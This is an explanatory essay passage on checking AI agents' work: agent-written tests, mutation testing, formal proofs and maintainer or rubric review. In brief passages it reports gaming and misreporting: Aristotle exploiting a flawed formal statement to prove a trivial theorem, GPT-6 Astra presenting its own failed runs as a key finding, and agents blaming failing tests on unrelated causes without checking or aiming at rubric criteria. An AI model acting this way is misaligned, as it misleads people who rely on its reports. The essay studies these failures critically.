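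This view has considerable merit. Putting back the details removed from the short issues restored the agents' performance, and most of the benefit came from a few questions. Foretellix notes that the fault in the GPS receiver was extremely easy to fix once people knew about it. Engineers knew about hydroplaning before the Warsaw accident but had not connected it with the rule for the spoilers. Writing down the assumptions behind the rule might have prompted someone to make that connection.

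Dijkstra wanted the written specification to be a "firewall" between two problems. The "pleasantness problem" is whether a machine that meets the specification is the one we want, and the "correctness problem" is how to build a machine that meets it. Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, replies that the separation is never complete. Even a programmer asked to print the first thousand prime numbers has to know what a prime number is, and the specification relies on this knowledge without stating it. For systems that act on the physical world, Jackson considers a clean separation impossible.

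So a longer statement relies less on what the reader already knows but can't avoid relying on it entirely. Jackson also observes that any general statement about the world may have unlimited exceptions. The missing sentence is easy to name after an accident, but beforehand it is one of thousands someone might have written, most of them about things that never go wrong. Foretellix complains that lists of requirements are already too long for anyone to hold in their head and understand what they imply.

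A patient enough author, or an AI model that can keep listing exceptions, might overcome much of this practical objection. In 1986 Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system, raised a deeper one. He argued that clients usually don't know what they want in the detail a program requires, and can't know until they have tried some versions of it. Until then, nobody knows enough to write the missing sentence. Brooks therefore recommended building prototypes early and growing software in stages.

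In 1973, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber had gone further by describing "wicked problems", such as poverty, that have no definitive statement because how people describe the problem depends on the solutions they have in mind. Someone who sees poverty as a lack of skills will try to improve schools, while someone who sees it as a lack of jobs will try to improve the economy. Every such problem can also be seen as a symptom of another one. In the payment example, the company could make the server ignore repeated requests, stop the phone from sending them, or ask why the connection was slow. It has to stop tracing causes at some point, but facts about the software don't determine where.

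Rittel and Webber were writing about public policy, and most programming tasks are far tamer, but even the bill-splitting app has a little of this difficulty. The diners who had soup want to pay for what they ordered, while others would rather split the bill evenly and avoid an argument. To settle the matter, the problem statement has to favour one group or offer both options. Defining "fair" more precisely won't make the diners agree.

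Some needs also can't be known in advance, even when everyone agrees. Jackson points out that a new system usually changes its environment, so *K* has to describe the world as it will be once people are using the system. Suppose the company watches how people order and finds that friends usually choose dishes at similar prices, so an even split seems fair. Once the app makes even splits automatic, some of them may start ordering the steak because the others will pay for part of it, and the company's observation will no longer be true.

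The two sides differ in practice over whether anyone could have answered the right question before the work began. For many software tasks someone could, and a fuller statement or an agent that asks good questions should be enough. When nobody could, the company has to build something, see how people use it and revise the statement. Agents make the building much faster, since one can write three versions of an app in the time a team once needed for one. Testing them on real diners still takes as long as before, and some attempts are hard to undo, such as a prototype that charges people twice.

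## Tests written by the agent, and proofs in place of tests

Agents can now write code faster than people can write tests for it. One proposed solution is to have the agent write the tests too, and another is to replace tests with a mathematical proof that the program is correct. Either check can pass incorrect code if it depends on the agent's interpretation of the task, because the code and the check may then share the same misunderstanding.

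Suppose the agent that writes split_bill overlooks the words "in cents" and takes the total to be in dollars. Its function multiplies the total by 100 before dividing it, and its test makes the same assumption:

```
split_bill(10, 3) == [334, 333, 333]
```

The test passes, but the app will call the function with 1000 for a ten-dollar bill, and the function will charge each of three friends more than $333. Any of the programmer's four original tests would have exposed the mistake.

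A test written by the agent checks the code against what the agent meant to write. It can catch a slip, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, but not a misreading of the task. Suppose an agent misreads 10 tasks out of 100 and makes a slip in 10 others, and its tests catch eight of the slips. Then 92 solutions pass, and 12 of them are wrong. If the tests caught every slip, 90 would pass, and 10 of them would still be wrong.

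### How well agents check their own work

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' own test results with those of hidden tests. In each of the benchmark's 73 tasks, which come from open-source projects, an agent builds a feature and then extends it over two to ten stages. At every stage it receives a list of requirements and the exact names and error messages that the hidden tests rely on, so it doesn't have to guess a name like `get_annotation`. It can write and run any tests of its own, but it never learns the hidden tests' results.

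Ten agents each worked through 263 stages. In 73.8% of the stages, the last tests the agent ran had passed. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the agents' last tests passed in about 77% of the stages that were right and 70% of those that were wrong. In the earlier notation, 1 − *a* − *b* is about 0.07. A value of 0 would mean that the tests gave no information about whether a stage was right.

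An agent's earlier mistakes account for much of this. When a stage failed the hidden tests, the agent missed the error 94.9% of the time and built the next stage on the faulty code. If its own tests then passed, the new stage was correct only 24.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% when the previous stage had passed the hidden tests. Either way, a pass on the agent's own tests made the new stage only one or two percentage points more likely to be correct.

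But mistakes also got past the agent's tests when it had started from sound code. In 239 such stages, the tests covered every listed requirement and passed, yet the work failed the hidden tests. The cause was wrong logic or a misread specification in 54.4% of these stages, and a missed case or unfinished work in another 24.3%. Wang, Wu and colleagues don't separate wrong logic from misreading, so the share due to misreading alone is unknown.

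The hidden tests seem to have been fair. In a sample of 60 of these stages, the first expectation that the agent's work did not meet was stated in the specifications in 34 cases, followed from them in 12, and followed from the existing code in 14.

Agents also learned little from tests that failed. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an existing fault. In only 23 of those 321 did it check this by running the same test on the code from before the stage. Some of these explanations were probably correct, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests.

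### Planting faults to grade a test suite

Even an agent that reads the task correctly may write tests that catch very little. Mutation testing measures this. It starts from a program that is known to be right, such as this version of split_bill:

```
def split_bill(total, people):
    share, left = divmod(total, people)
    return [share + 1] * left + [share] * (people - left)
```

In mutation testing, the tester makes copies of the program, called mutants, and plants one small fault in each. The tester then runs the whole test suite on each mutant. The suite catches, or "kills", a mutant if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the number of mutants caught divided by the total number of mutants.

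The table gives the results for four mutants and three suites. The first suite has the three tests where the division leaves no remainder, the second adds the test that divides 1,000 cents among three people, and the third adds a test that divides 1,001 cents among three.

| Planted fault | Three tests | Four tests | Five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the remainder | missed | caught | caught |
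| Gives every odd cent to the first person | missed | missed | caught |
| Adds two cents to the larger shares instead of one | missed | caught | caught |
| Returns an empty list for a party of one | caught | caught | caught |
| Mutation score | 25% | 75% | 100% |

All three suites run every line of the function, so line coverage doesn't distinguish them. The second fault survives the four tests because a remainder of one cent has to go to one person anyway. With 1,001 cents, two are left over, and the mutant returns [335, 333, 333] instead of [334, 334, 333].

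Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, used mutation testing to grade the test suites that agents write for whole programs. They took 165 open-source command-line programs and produced a specification of each, typically about 5,600 words long. An agent wrote a complete test suite from the specification alone. They ran the suite on an average of 74 mutants per program, each of which broke one requirement. They discarded any test that the original program failed, since a test that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

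The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%, and the other four caught less than 40%. The projects' reference suites caught all of them, because the researchers kept only mutants that those suites could catch.

Misreading the specifications was not the main problem this time. On average, 88% of the agents' tests were valid, meaning the original program passed them. Programs that the same agents wrote from the same specifications passed 82% of the reference tests. Running the original program should have cleared up any doubt about what it does, but letting GPT-5.6 Sol do so while it wrote its tests raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

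Sol's suites were about a fifth of the size of the reference suites and left out many combinations of inputs. For example, the program ast-grep searches code for a pattern in any number of files, and one mutant ignores every file after the first. Opus caught it by testing a search of two files, while Sol tested only a search of one. An ordinary loop over the files handles the second one automatically, but a tester has to think of that case. This may be why agents can build programs that they can't test well.

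Opus wrote nearly as many tests as the reference suites contain, but some of its tests were too loose. One mutant, a program with a deliberately introduced bug, produced a script for the wrong command shell, Zsh instead of Elvish. It passed because Opus's test checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands.

The share of real bugs that agents would miss could be lower or higher than 45%. Most of the mutants fail only one reference test, so they are unusually hard to catch, and real mistakes are often cruder. But the agents also had far more detailed specifications than most programs come with. On 30 programs with extensive official documentation, Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when it had to work from that documentation instead of the specifications.

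Agent-written tests can also miss cruder faults. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write tests for existing code, then replaced the code with a stub that does nothing. One task concerned `handle_mail_rule`, which applies a user's rules to incoming email in the document-management program paperless-ngx. The stub replaced the whole function with `return 0`.

GPT-5.4 chose to test a mailbox in which the program had already seen every message. In outline, its test made three checks:

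```
assert result == 0
assert call_count == 0
assert len(messages) == 2
```

When there is nothing to process, the real function and the stub both return zero, make no calls and leave both messages in place. The check has the same weakness as the τ-bench tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. The reference tests require the function to change something. In one, it deletes messages and the mailbox shrinks from three messages to one, which an empty function can't do.

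An agent could find this weakness by emptying the function and rerunning its tests, but few agents do anything similar. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, Opus 5 tried to create its own mutants more often than any other agent, but did so for only 33 of the 165 programs.

Tests written by a second agent that hasn't seen the code would be more independent, but different models overlook many of the same things. When Egashira and colleagues combined the test suites written by Opus, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the combined suite caught 59% of all mutants, up only slightly from 54% for Opus's suite alone.

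### What a proof covers

A proof avoids the problem of choosing inputs. The programmer first states what the program should do as a theorem. For split_bill, the theorem could be that, for every total of zero or more cents and every party of at least one person, the answer has the three properties of a correct split: the right number of shares, the right sum, and no two shares more than a cent apart.

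It takes a few lines to prove that the shares add up to the total. Dividing the total by the number of people gives

total = people × share + left,

where left is smaller than the number of people. The function charges share + 1 to as many people as there are cents left, and share to everyone else. Together they pay

left × (share + 1) + (people − left) × share = people × share + left = total.

This holds for bills of any size, whereas the hundred million calls imagined earlier would cover only bills up to $10,000 and groups of up to a hundred people. Proofs about real programs are far longer, so people write them in a formal language and a program called a proof checker verifies each step. This method is called formal verification.

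A proof checker is also much harder to fool than a test suite, which makes it attractive as a check on AI. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because "the proof checker will reject any invalid proof" and the agent has to try again. Even an agent that aims only to pass the checker has to produce a valid proof.

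But the proof shows only that the code satisfies the theorem, and the theorem can be wrong. If the programmer forgets to require that the shares add up to the total, the function that loses a cent satisfies the theorem, and so does one that charges everybody nothing. And if the agent that mistook the total for dollars also writes the theorem, the theorem will require the shares to add up to 100 times the total. The agent can prove that its code meets this requirement, and the checker will accept the proof. A proof is therefore no more independent than a test if the same misreading produced the theorem.

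Some properties, such as not crashing, need hardly any interpretation because almost everyone wants programs to have them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Formal verification has usually taken experts years. The proofs started from fuzz tests, which feed a library many random inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

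According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes its input to a library. They establish that the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB, which is far too many inputs to test individually.

The guarantee has limits besides the size of the input. It applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and it doesn't extend to code that the fuzz tests never reach. It also doesn't show that the output is right, since a split_bill that returned an empty list for every bill would never crash.

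### Bugs in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied how verified programs go wrong in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system stores copies of data on several computers and must keep them consistent even when messages are lost or machines fail. The rules for doing this, called protocols, are notoriously hard to program correctly.

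The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols, the part the proofs covered. In four widely used systems without proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. Those systems are larger and have many more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but the proofs do seem to have kept bugs out of the protocols.

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the unverified code that connects the proven part to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, assumed that a single read from the network would always return a client's whole request, so the server crashed when only part of the request had arrived. The proofs relied on assumptions about the surroundings, the *K* in Zave and Jackson's *K*, *S* ⊢ *R*, and those assumptions turned out to be false.

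Three more bugs were in the verification tools. In one case, the program that ran IronFleet's prover failed to detect the prover's crash message and reported that the code had passed. It would have done the same for code that asserted something false. The parts of the tools that reason about proofs had no such bugs.

The last two were in the specifications. IronFleet removes duplicate requests, so that a request sent twice takes effect once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. A payment server with the same gap in its specification could charge customers twice and still have a valid proof. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they didn't understand the guarantee to include removing duplicates.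 A customer who thought it did would have had no warning from the proof.

The other specification bug was in an example program for Chapar, in which one user uploads a photo and then announces it in a post. A second user who can read the post should also be able to see the photo. The program was supposed to check this, but it checked the post a second time instead, and that check could never fail.

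Fonseca and colleagues propose mutation testing for specifications, in which a tool disables parts of the program at random and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be incomplete. Their tool rediscovered the missing requirement in IronFleet, although in one function it needed about 8,000 attempts on average. They also recommend tests for the specification, ideally written by developers who did not write the specification.

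### Proving an easier problem

There are clear cases in mathematics of AI proving the wrong theorem. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the more than one thousand problems Paul Erdős left behind. Problem 124 is to determine which whole numbers are sums of powers of certain other numbers. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

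The proof was valid and answered a question Erdős had asked. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), an online discussion among mathematicians, Bloom explained that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem. Aristotle solved the easier one, from two collections of problems published in 1997. Its proof appeared not to apply to the harder version, from the original 1996 paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, so the problem followed from a known result. Bloom thought Erdős might simply have miswritten the problem, but called this speculation.

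In this case, the formal theorem matched the written problem, but the written problem was probably not the one Erdős had in mind. The translation into Lean can also go wrong. On problem 480, according to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formal statement. Both proofs were valid for the formal statements they were checked against, so the checker had no grounds to reject them.

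Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give an idea of how often this happens. They ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary language. An AI verifier picked out 212 answers as possibly correct, and mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them:

| Verdict | Answers |
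|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Valid, but for a problem Erdős didn't intend | 50 |
| Valid for the intended problem | 13 |

A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed answers and kept the other 63, but 50 of those (79%) misread the problem. Most of the misreadings came from ambiguous terms, because nobody had given Aletheia the website's definitions. Others came from errors on the website or in Erdős's own writing.

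The share is so high partly because the problems were hard. An agent that can rarely solve the intended problem will succeed mostly where an error in the wording has made the problem easier. On problems that Aletheia could usually solve as intended, the share would probably be much lower.

The remedy is for someone who understands the problem to write the formal statement of the theorem, or at least to read it closely. For problem 367, Boris Alexeev let Aristotle complete the formal proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", as Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reports. When AI agents formalised a theorem from quantum computing, a mathematician who had co-written the original paper helped to check the formal statement and every definition behind it. This was needed because Lean cannot verify whether a formal statement faithfully expresses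 the informal one, as *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) explains.

Reading the theorem takes far less work than reading the proof. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a project that gathered its main statements and the definitions they need into 170 lines, less than 1% of the total. In September 2026, Claude completed a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) states the theorem in one line: no positive integers *a*, *b*, *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for any *n* > 2.

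Most software has no such short statement. The median program in TestSuiteBench has about 7,000 lines of code, and its specification takes thousands of words. A theorem that covered the whole specification would be long enough to contain its own mistakes, and checking it would take almost as much reading as reviewing the code. For programs like these, it seems more practical to prove a few short, important properties, such as that the shares always add up to the bill, and to test the rest.

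## Judging the work as its users would

A maintainer who merges a patch may have to repair and extend the code for years, so besides whether it passes the tests, they care whether it follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. A client who commissions a drawing has to decide whether it is worth paying for. Reviewers like these can notice problems in work that passes its tests, such as the wrong results and missing libraries described in earlier sections.

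A reviewer's rejection does not necessarily mean that the work is a false pass. A maintainer could reject a fix to Django's flush because the code is untidy, even though it meets every requirement in the issue.

### Eighteen tasks with thorough tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared tests with human review on 18 issues from two open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each issue. METR gave the issues to a simple agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and graded its patches with the developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see. The agent passed 38% of the time.

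METR's staff then read one randomly chosen patch for each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial further work. Four had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
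| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Except in the first row, the patches that passed had about as many faults as those that failed. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji made up of several characters. The agent's function passed 26 tests, and METR's reviewers considered it functionally identical to the human one. But it was longer than necessary and didn't use the library's existing function for counting such characters. The patch also lacked adequate tests and documentation. The reviewers thought a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

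For the four passing patches, the average estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a typical task. So a patch that nobody would merge as it stands can still save its user some work. METR acknowledges that these estimates are very rough, because its staff had not written the original solutions.

Four passing patches are also too few to show how often a passing patch is ready to merge. If half were, a sample of four would still contain none that were ready one time in 16. Both projects are mature and have demanding standards, and a better scaffold or more specific instructions might have helped the agent meet them.

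### METR's study with maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which the projects' own maintainers reviewed the patches. The tasks were easier than in the earlier study, and the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 before.

Four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and used five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches and failed the other 31, which METR used to look for false failures. In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject.

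The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would real contributions. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to one they would merge. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI model had written each patch. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks because the code was so old, but METR told them that the patches had passed tests.

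METR also made allowances for the agents by removing leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers not to require new tests. The second allowance matters a good deal because 14 of the 15 patches in the earlier study had too few tests.

Maintainers may also reject good work, so METR gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptance, so most of the rejected patches were apparently close.

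To adjust for this strictness, METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers would accept an agent's patches for 34% of the issues, the agent's adjusted rate is 50%. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.32, which treats the maintainers as a test that rejects 32% of good patches and never accepts a bad one.

After the adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the agents' SWE-bench scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. These two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have accepted about 23% of all attempts, or about 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches even after the adjustment, although these averages put the share a little above 40%.

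The baseline is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap anywhere from about 15 to 29 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points doesn't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches as code already in their project, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too large. But if they accepted some bad patches, fewer of the agents' patches were good than the adjusted rates suggest. None of these problems seems likely to eliminate the gap.

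METR also tried a lower standard, counting a patch as a success if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to one they would merge. The agents still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so fussiness about finishing touches doesn't explain the gap either.

The maintainers rejected some passing patches because they didn't resolve the issue or broke other code. These are false passes, like those other researchers found by writing extra tests. The maintainers rejected other patches for poor quality, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't do the main job. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems. Claude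 Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

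METR says its results don't establish a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after a reviewer comments on it. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, and objects only to reading a score of 60% to mean that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, so the size of the gap may be quite different today.

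### FrontierCode

Among newer work, the closest evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Cognition had maintainers write down in advance what they would require of a patch, instead of having them read every one. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers took part and spent over 40 hours on each task.

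Each task has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of criteria it meets.

Ordinary tests check the patch's behaviour. Other criteria limit which files the agent may change, or require the agent's own tests to fail on the old code. An AI model reads the patch to judge its style. If a good patch would fail a test only because it uses a different function name, another model adapts the test or the code to make the names match. This would have prevented the false failures on the Pylint task. Each task's author also tried to get a high score with deliberately wrong work, and to write a valid solution that the rubric would reject.

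In one task, a C++ program prints warnings in many places, and the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user currently sees the same text either way, so a test of current behaviour couldn't have caught the problem. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero, though another maintainer might have merged it and tidied it afterwards.

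In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led FrontierCode with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revision that gives zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use, such as consulting a source that contains the solution. By October, the best score on the revised set of 100 was 54.6%.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks from more projects, with 43% more blockers. Some of the new criteria check whether the agent is thorough. For example, the prompt may report a bug in one part of the code when a related part has the same bug, and the agent should fix both.

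| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 grew from 10 to 28 points, so the apparent gap between two models depends a good deal on how much the reviewer expects. The scores are not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. No patch can score more than 100%, so the share that cleared all the blockers must be at least as high as the score, and is probably higher.

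Thoroughness criteria enforce requirements that the task statement doesn't spell out. Some SWE-bench tests were faulty because they also enforced unstated requirements, such as the name `get_annotation`, which a programmer could not have guessed. Requiring a fix for the second bug is different because a programmer can find it by reading the code. Some cases will be borderline, and FrontierCode relies on its maintainers to settle them.

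Cognition has a direct interest in the results. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the company's model with its score of 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. A month later, SWE-2 scored less than half that on version 2.0. Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition trained SWE-2, fell by almost the same amount, which suggests that Cognition had not tuned SWE-2 to the older benchmark. SWE-2 was about six points ahead of Kimi K3 on both versions, so its gains from training carried over.

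Other claims are harder to check because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. In one place, Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode has 81% fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro. Elsewhere, they apply the 81% to false positives and false negatives together, and compare FrontierCode with "other leading benchmarks". The first claim is narrower, so it is the safer reading.

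### Clients and employers

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* extends this kind of review to freelance work, including architecture, video and product design. It covers 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, half of which took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and evaluators judge whether its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard.

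The benchmark's makers found that 45.6% of the agents' failures involved poor-quality work and 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as a video cut short or missing files. Some failures had more than one cause. A client would notice most of these problems immediately, but it would be very hard to write a program that could check for them across 3D models, videos and floor plans.

The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025 (date from the newsletter Import AI, 2026). In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

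This rise reflects larger budgets and criticism from a second agent as well as better models. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 on each project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The gains are real, since a company could use the same methods, but they come from the whole system rather than the model alone. They also show that agents can improve quickly on work that no automatic test can grade.

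OpenAI's GDPval, where experts also grade the results, covers a wide range of office work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed it alongside the Remote Labor Index and another benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with practical usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean an agent could do a whole job. Someone has already defined the project and gathered the files, so these benchmarks test much less of the problem framing that METR's judgement tasks require.

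In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried to get closer to testing a whole job by giving AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results with rubrics based on what Epoch expects of its employees. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from an employee. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A check that the experiment had run and produced a report would have passed, but anyone who relied on the report would have drawn a false conclusion.

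The 65% average also excludes a task that AI usually does well. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The average therefore understates how much of the original list AI could do.

These scores are easy to confuse because all of them are percentages of something that a user cares about.

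| Evaluation | Who applies the standard | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
| METR's maintainer study | Maintainers reading patches | Issues with a patch they would merge, adjusted for the human baseline |
| FrontierCode | Tests and AI models using maintainers' rubrics | Weighted criteria met, with zero for any failed blocker |
| Remote Labor Index | Evaluators comparing the work with a professional's | Projects a reasonable client would accept |
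| Epoch's trial | Epoch, using its staff's standards | Criteria met, with credit for partial work |

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and meets 13 of the 20 criteria on each. Epoch's method gives it 65%. FrontierCode's method gives it zero if, on every task, the seven criteria the agent missed include a blocker. An employer who wants a first draft may care more about the 65%, while one who wants to hand over the work entirely should look at the zero.

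### Are reviewers better than tests?

A reviewer's verdict is also a proxy, because a maintainer who merges a patch is predicting that it will work and be easy to maintain, and the prediction may be wrong. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project had merged. Cognition says its reviews often found subtle mistakes in the merged code, including one security vulnerability that nobody had reported.

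Reviewers also disagree, as METR's baseline shows. The Remote Labor Index reports higher agreement, 94.4%, among evaluators who decide by a majority of three, but evaluators can easily agree when agents fail almost every project. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Agreement of 94% on an agent with an automation rate of 41% would be much better evidence of reliability, since chance alone would produce agreement only about half the time.

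Appearance can sway a reviewer too. For one project in the index, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. An evaluator might have accepted the work after looking only at the picture, but would have rejected it after opening the model. Training agents on reviewers' verdicts would reward work that looks good when checked only as closely as reviewers usually check, much as training on tests rewards work that passes them.

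The objection about local taste is only partly fair. Epoch wants simple charts and stdlib's maintainers want thorough documentation, while a programmer who needs a script for one afternoon may want neither. METR notes that many projects have lower standards than the two it studied. Yet meeting local taste is often part of what a project needs, since code with hundreds of contributors is easier to maintain if they all write in a similar way. METR thinks it somewhat unlikely that such conventions will matter less when AI agents maintain the code, because clear and well-tested code is useful in any large project. A verdict based on local standards is therefore good evidence about that project but weaker evidence about others.

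The most practical objection is the amount of human work required. Maintainers spent more than 6,000 hours on FrontierCode, at 40 hours for each of 150 tasks, or about three years of full-time work. Cognition can apply the resulting rubrics to any number of patches, but the Remote Labor Index needs new reviews for every agent. With three evaluators for each project, that means about 700 verdicts per agent.

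Blinding, human baselines and rubrics each deal with part of this. METR's maintainers weren't told which patches were AI-written, so they couldn't mark them down for the label, though they may have recognised some from their style. A study of users' verdicts is hard to interpret without a human baseline. METR's took only 47 extra reviews. Without it, the gap between tests and maintainers would have looked almost 11 points wider, and nobody would have known how much of it came from the maintainers' own strictness.

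A rubric puts a reviewer's taste in writing, so that others can dispute it, and applies the same standard to every agent. It also has some of the weaknesses of tests. Its author has to foresee what agents will do wrong, and agents can learn to aim at the criteria. Cognition tries to cheat its own rubrics, which is a sensible precaution but only covers tricks that somebody thought of. A rubric probably works best when it helps people who still read some of the work.

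### AI judges in place of experts

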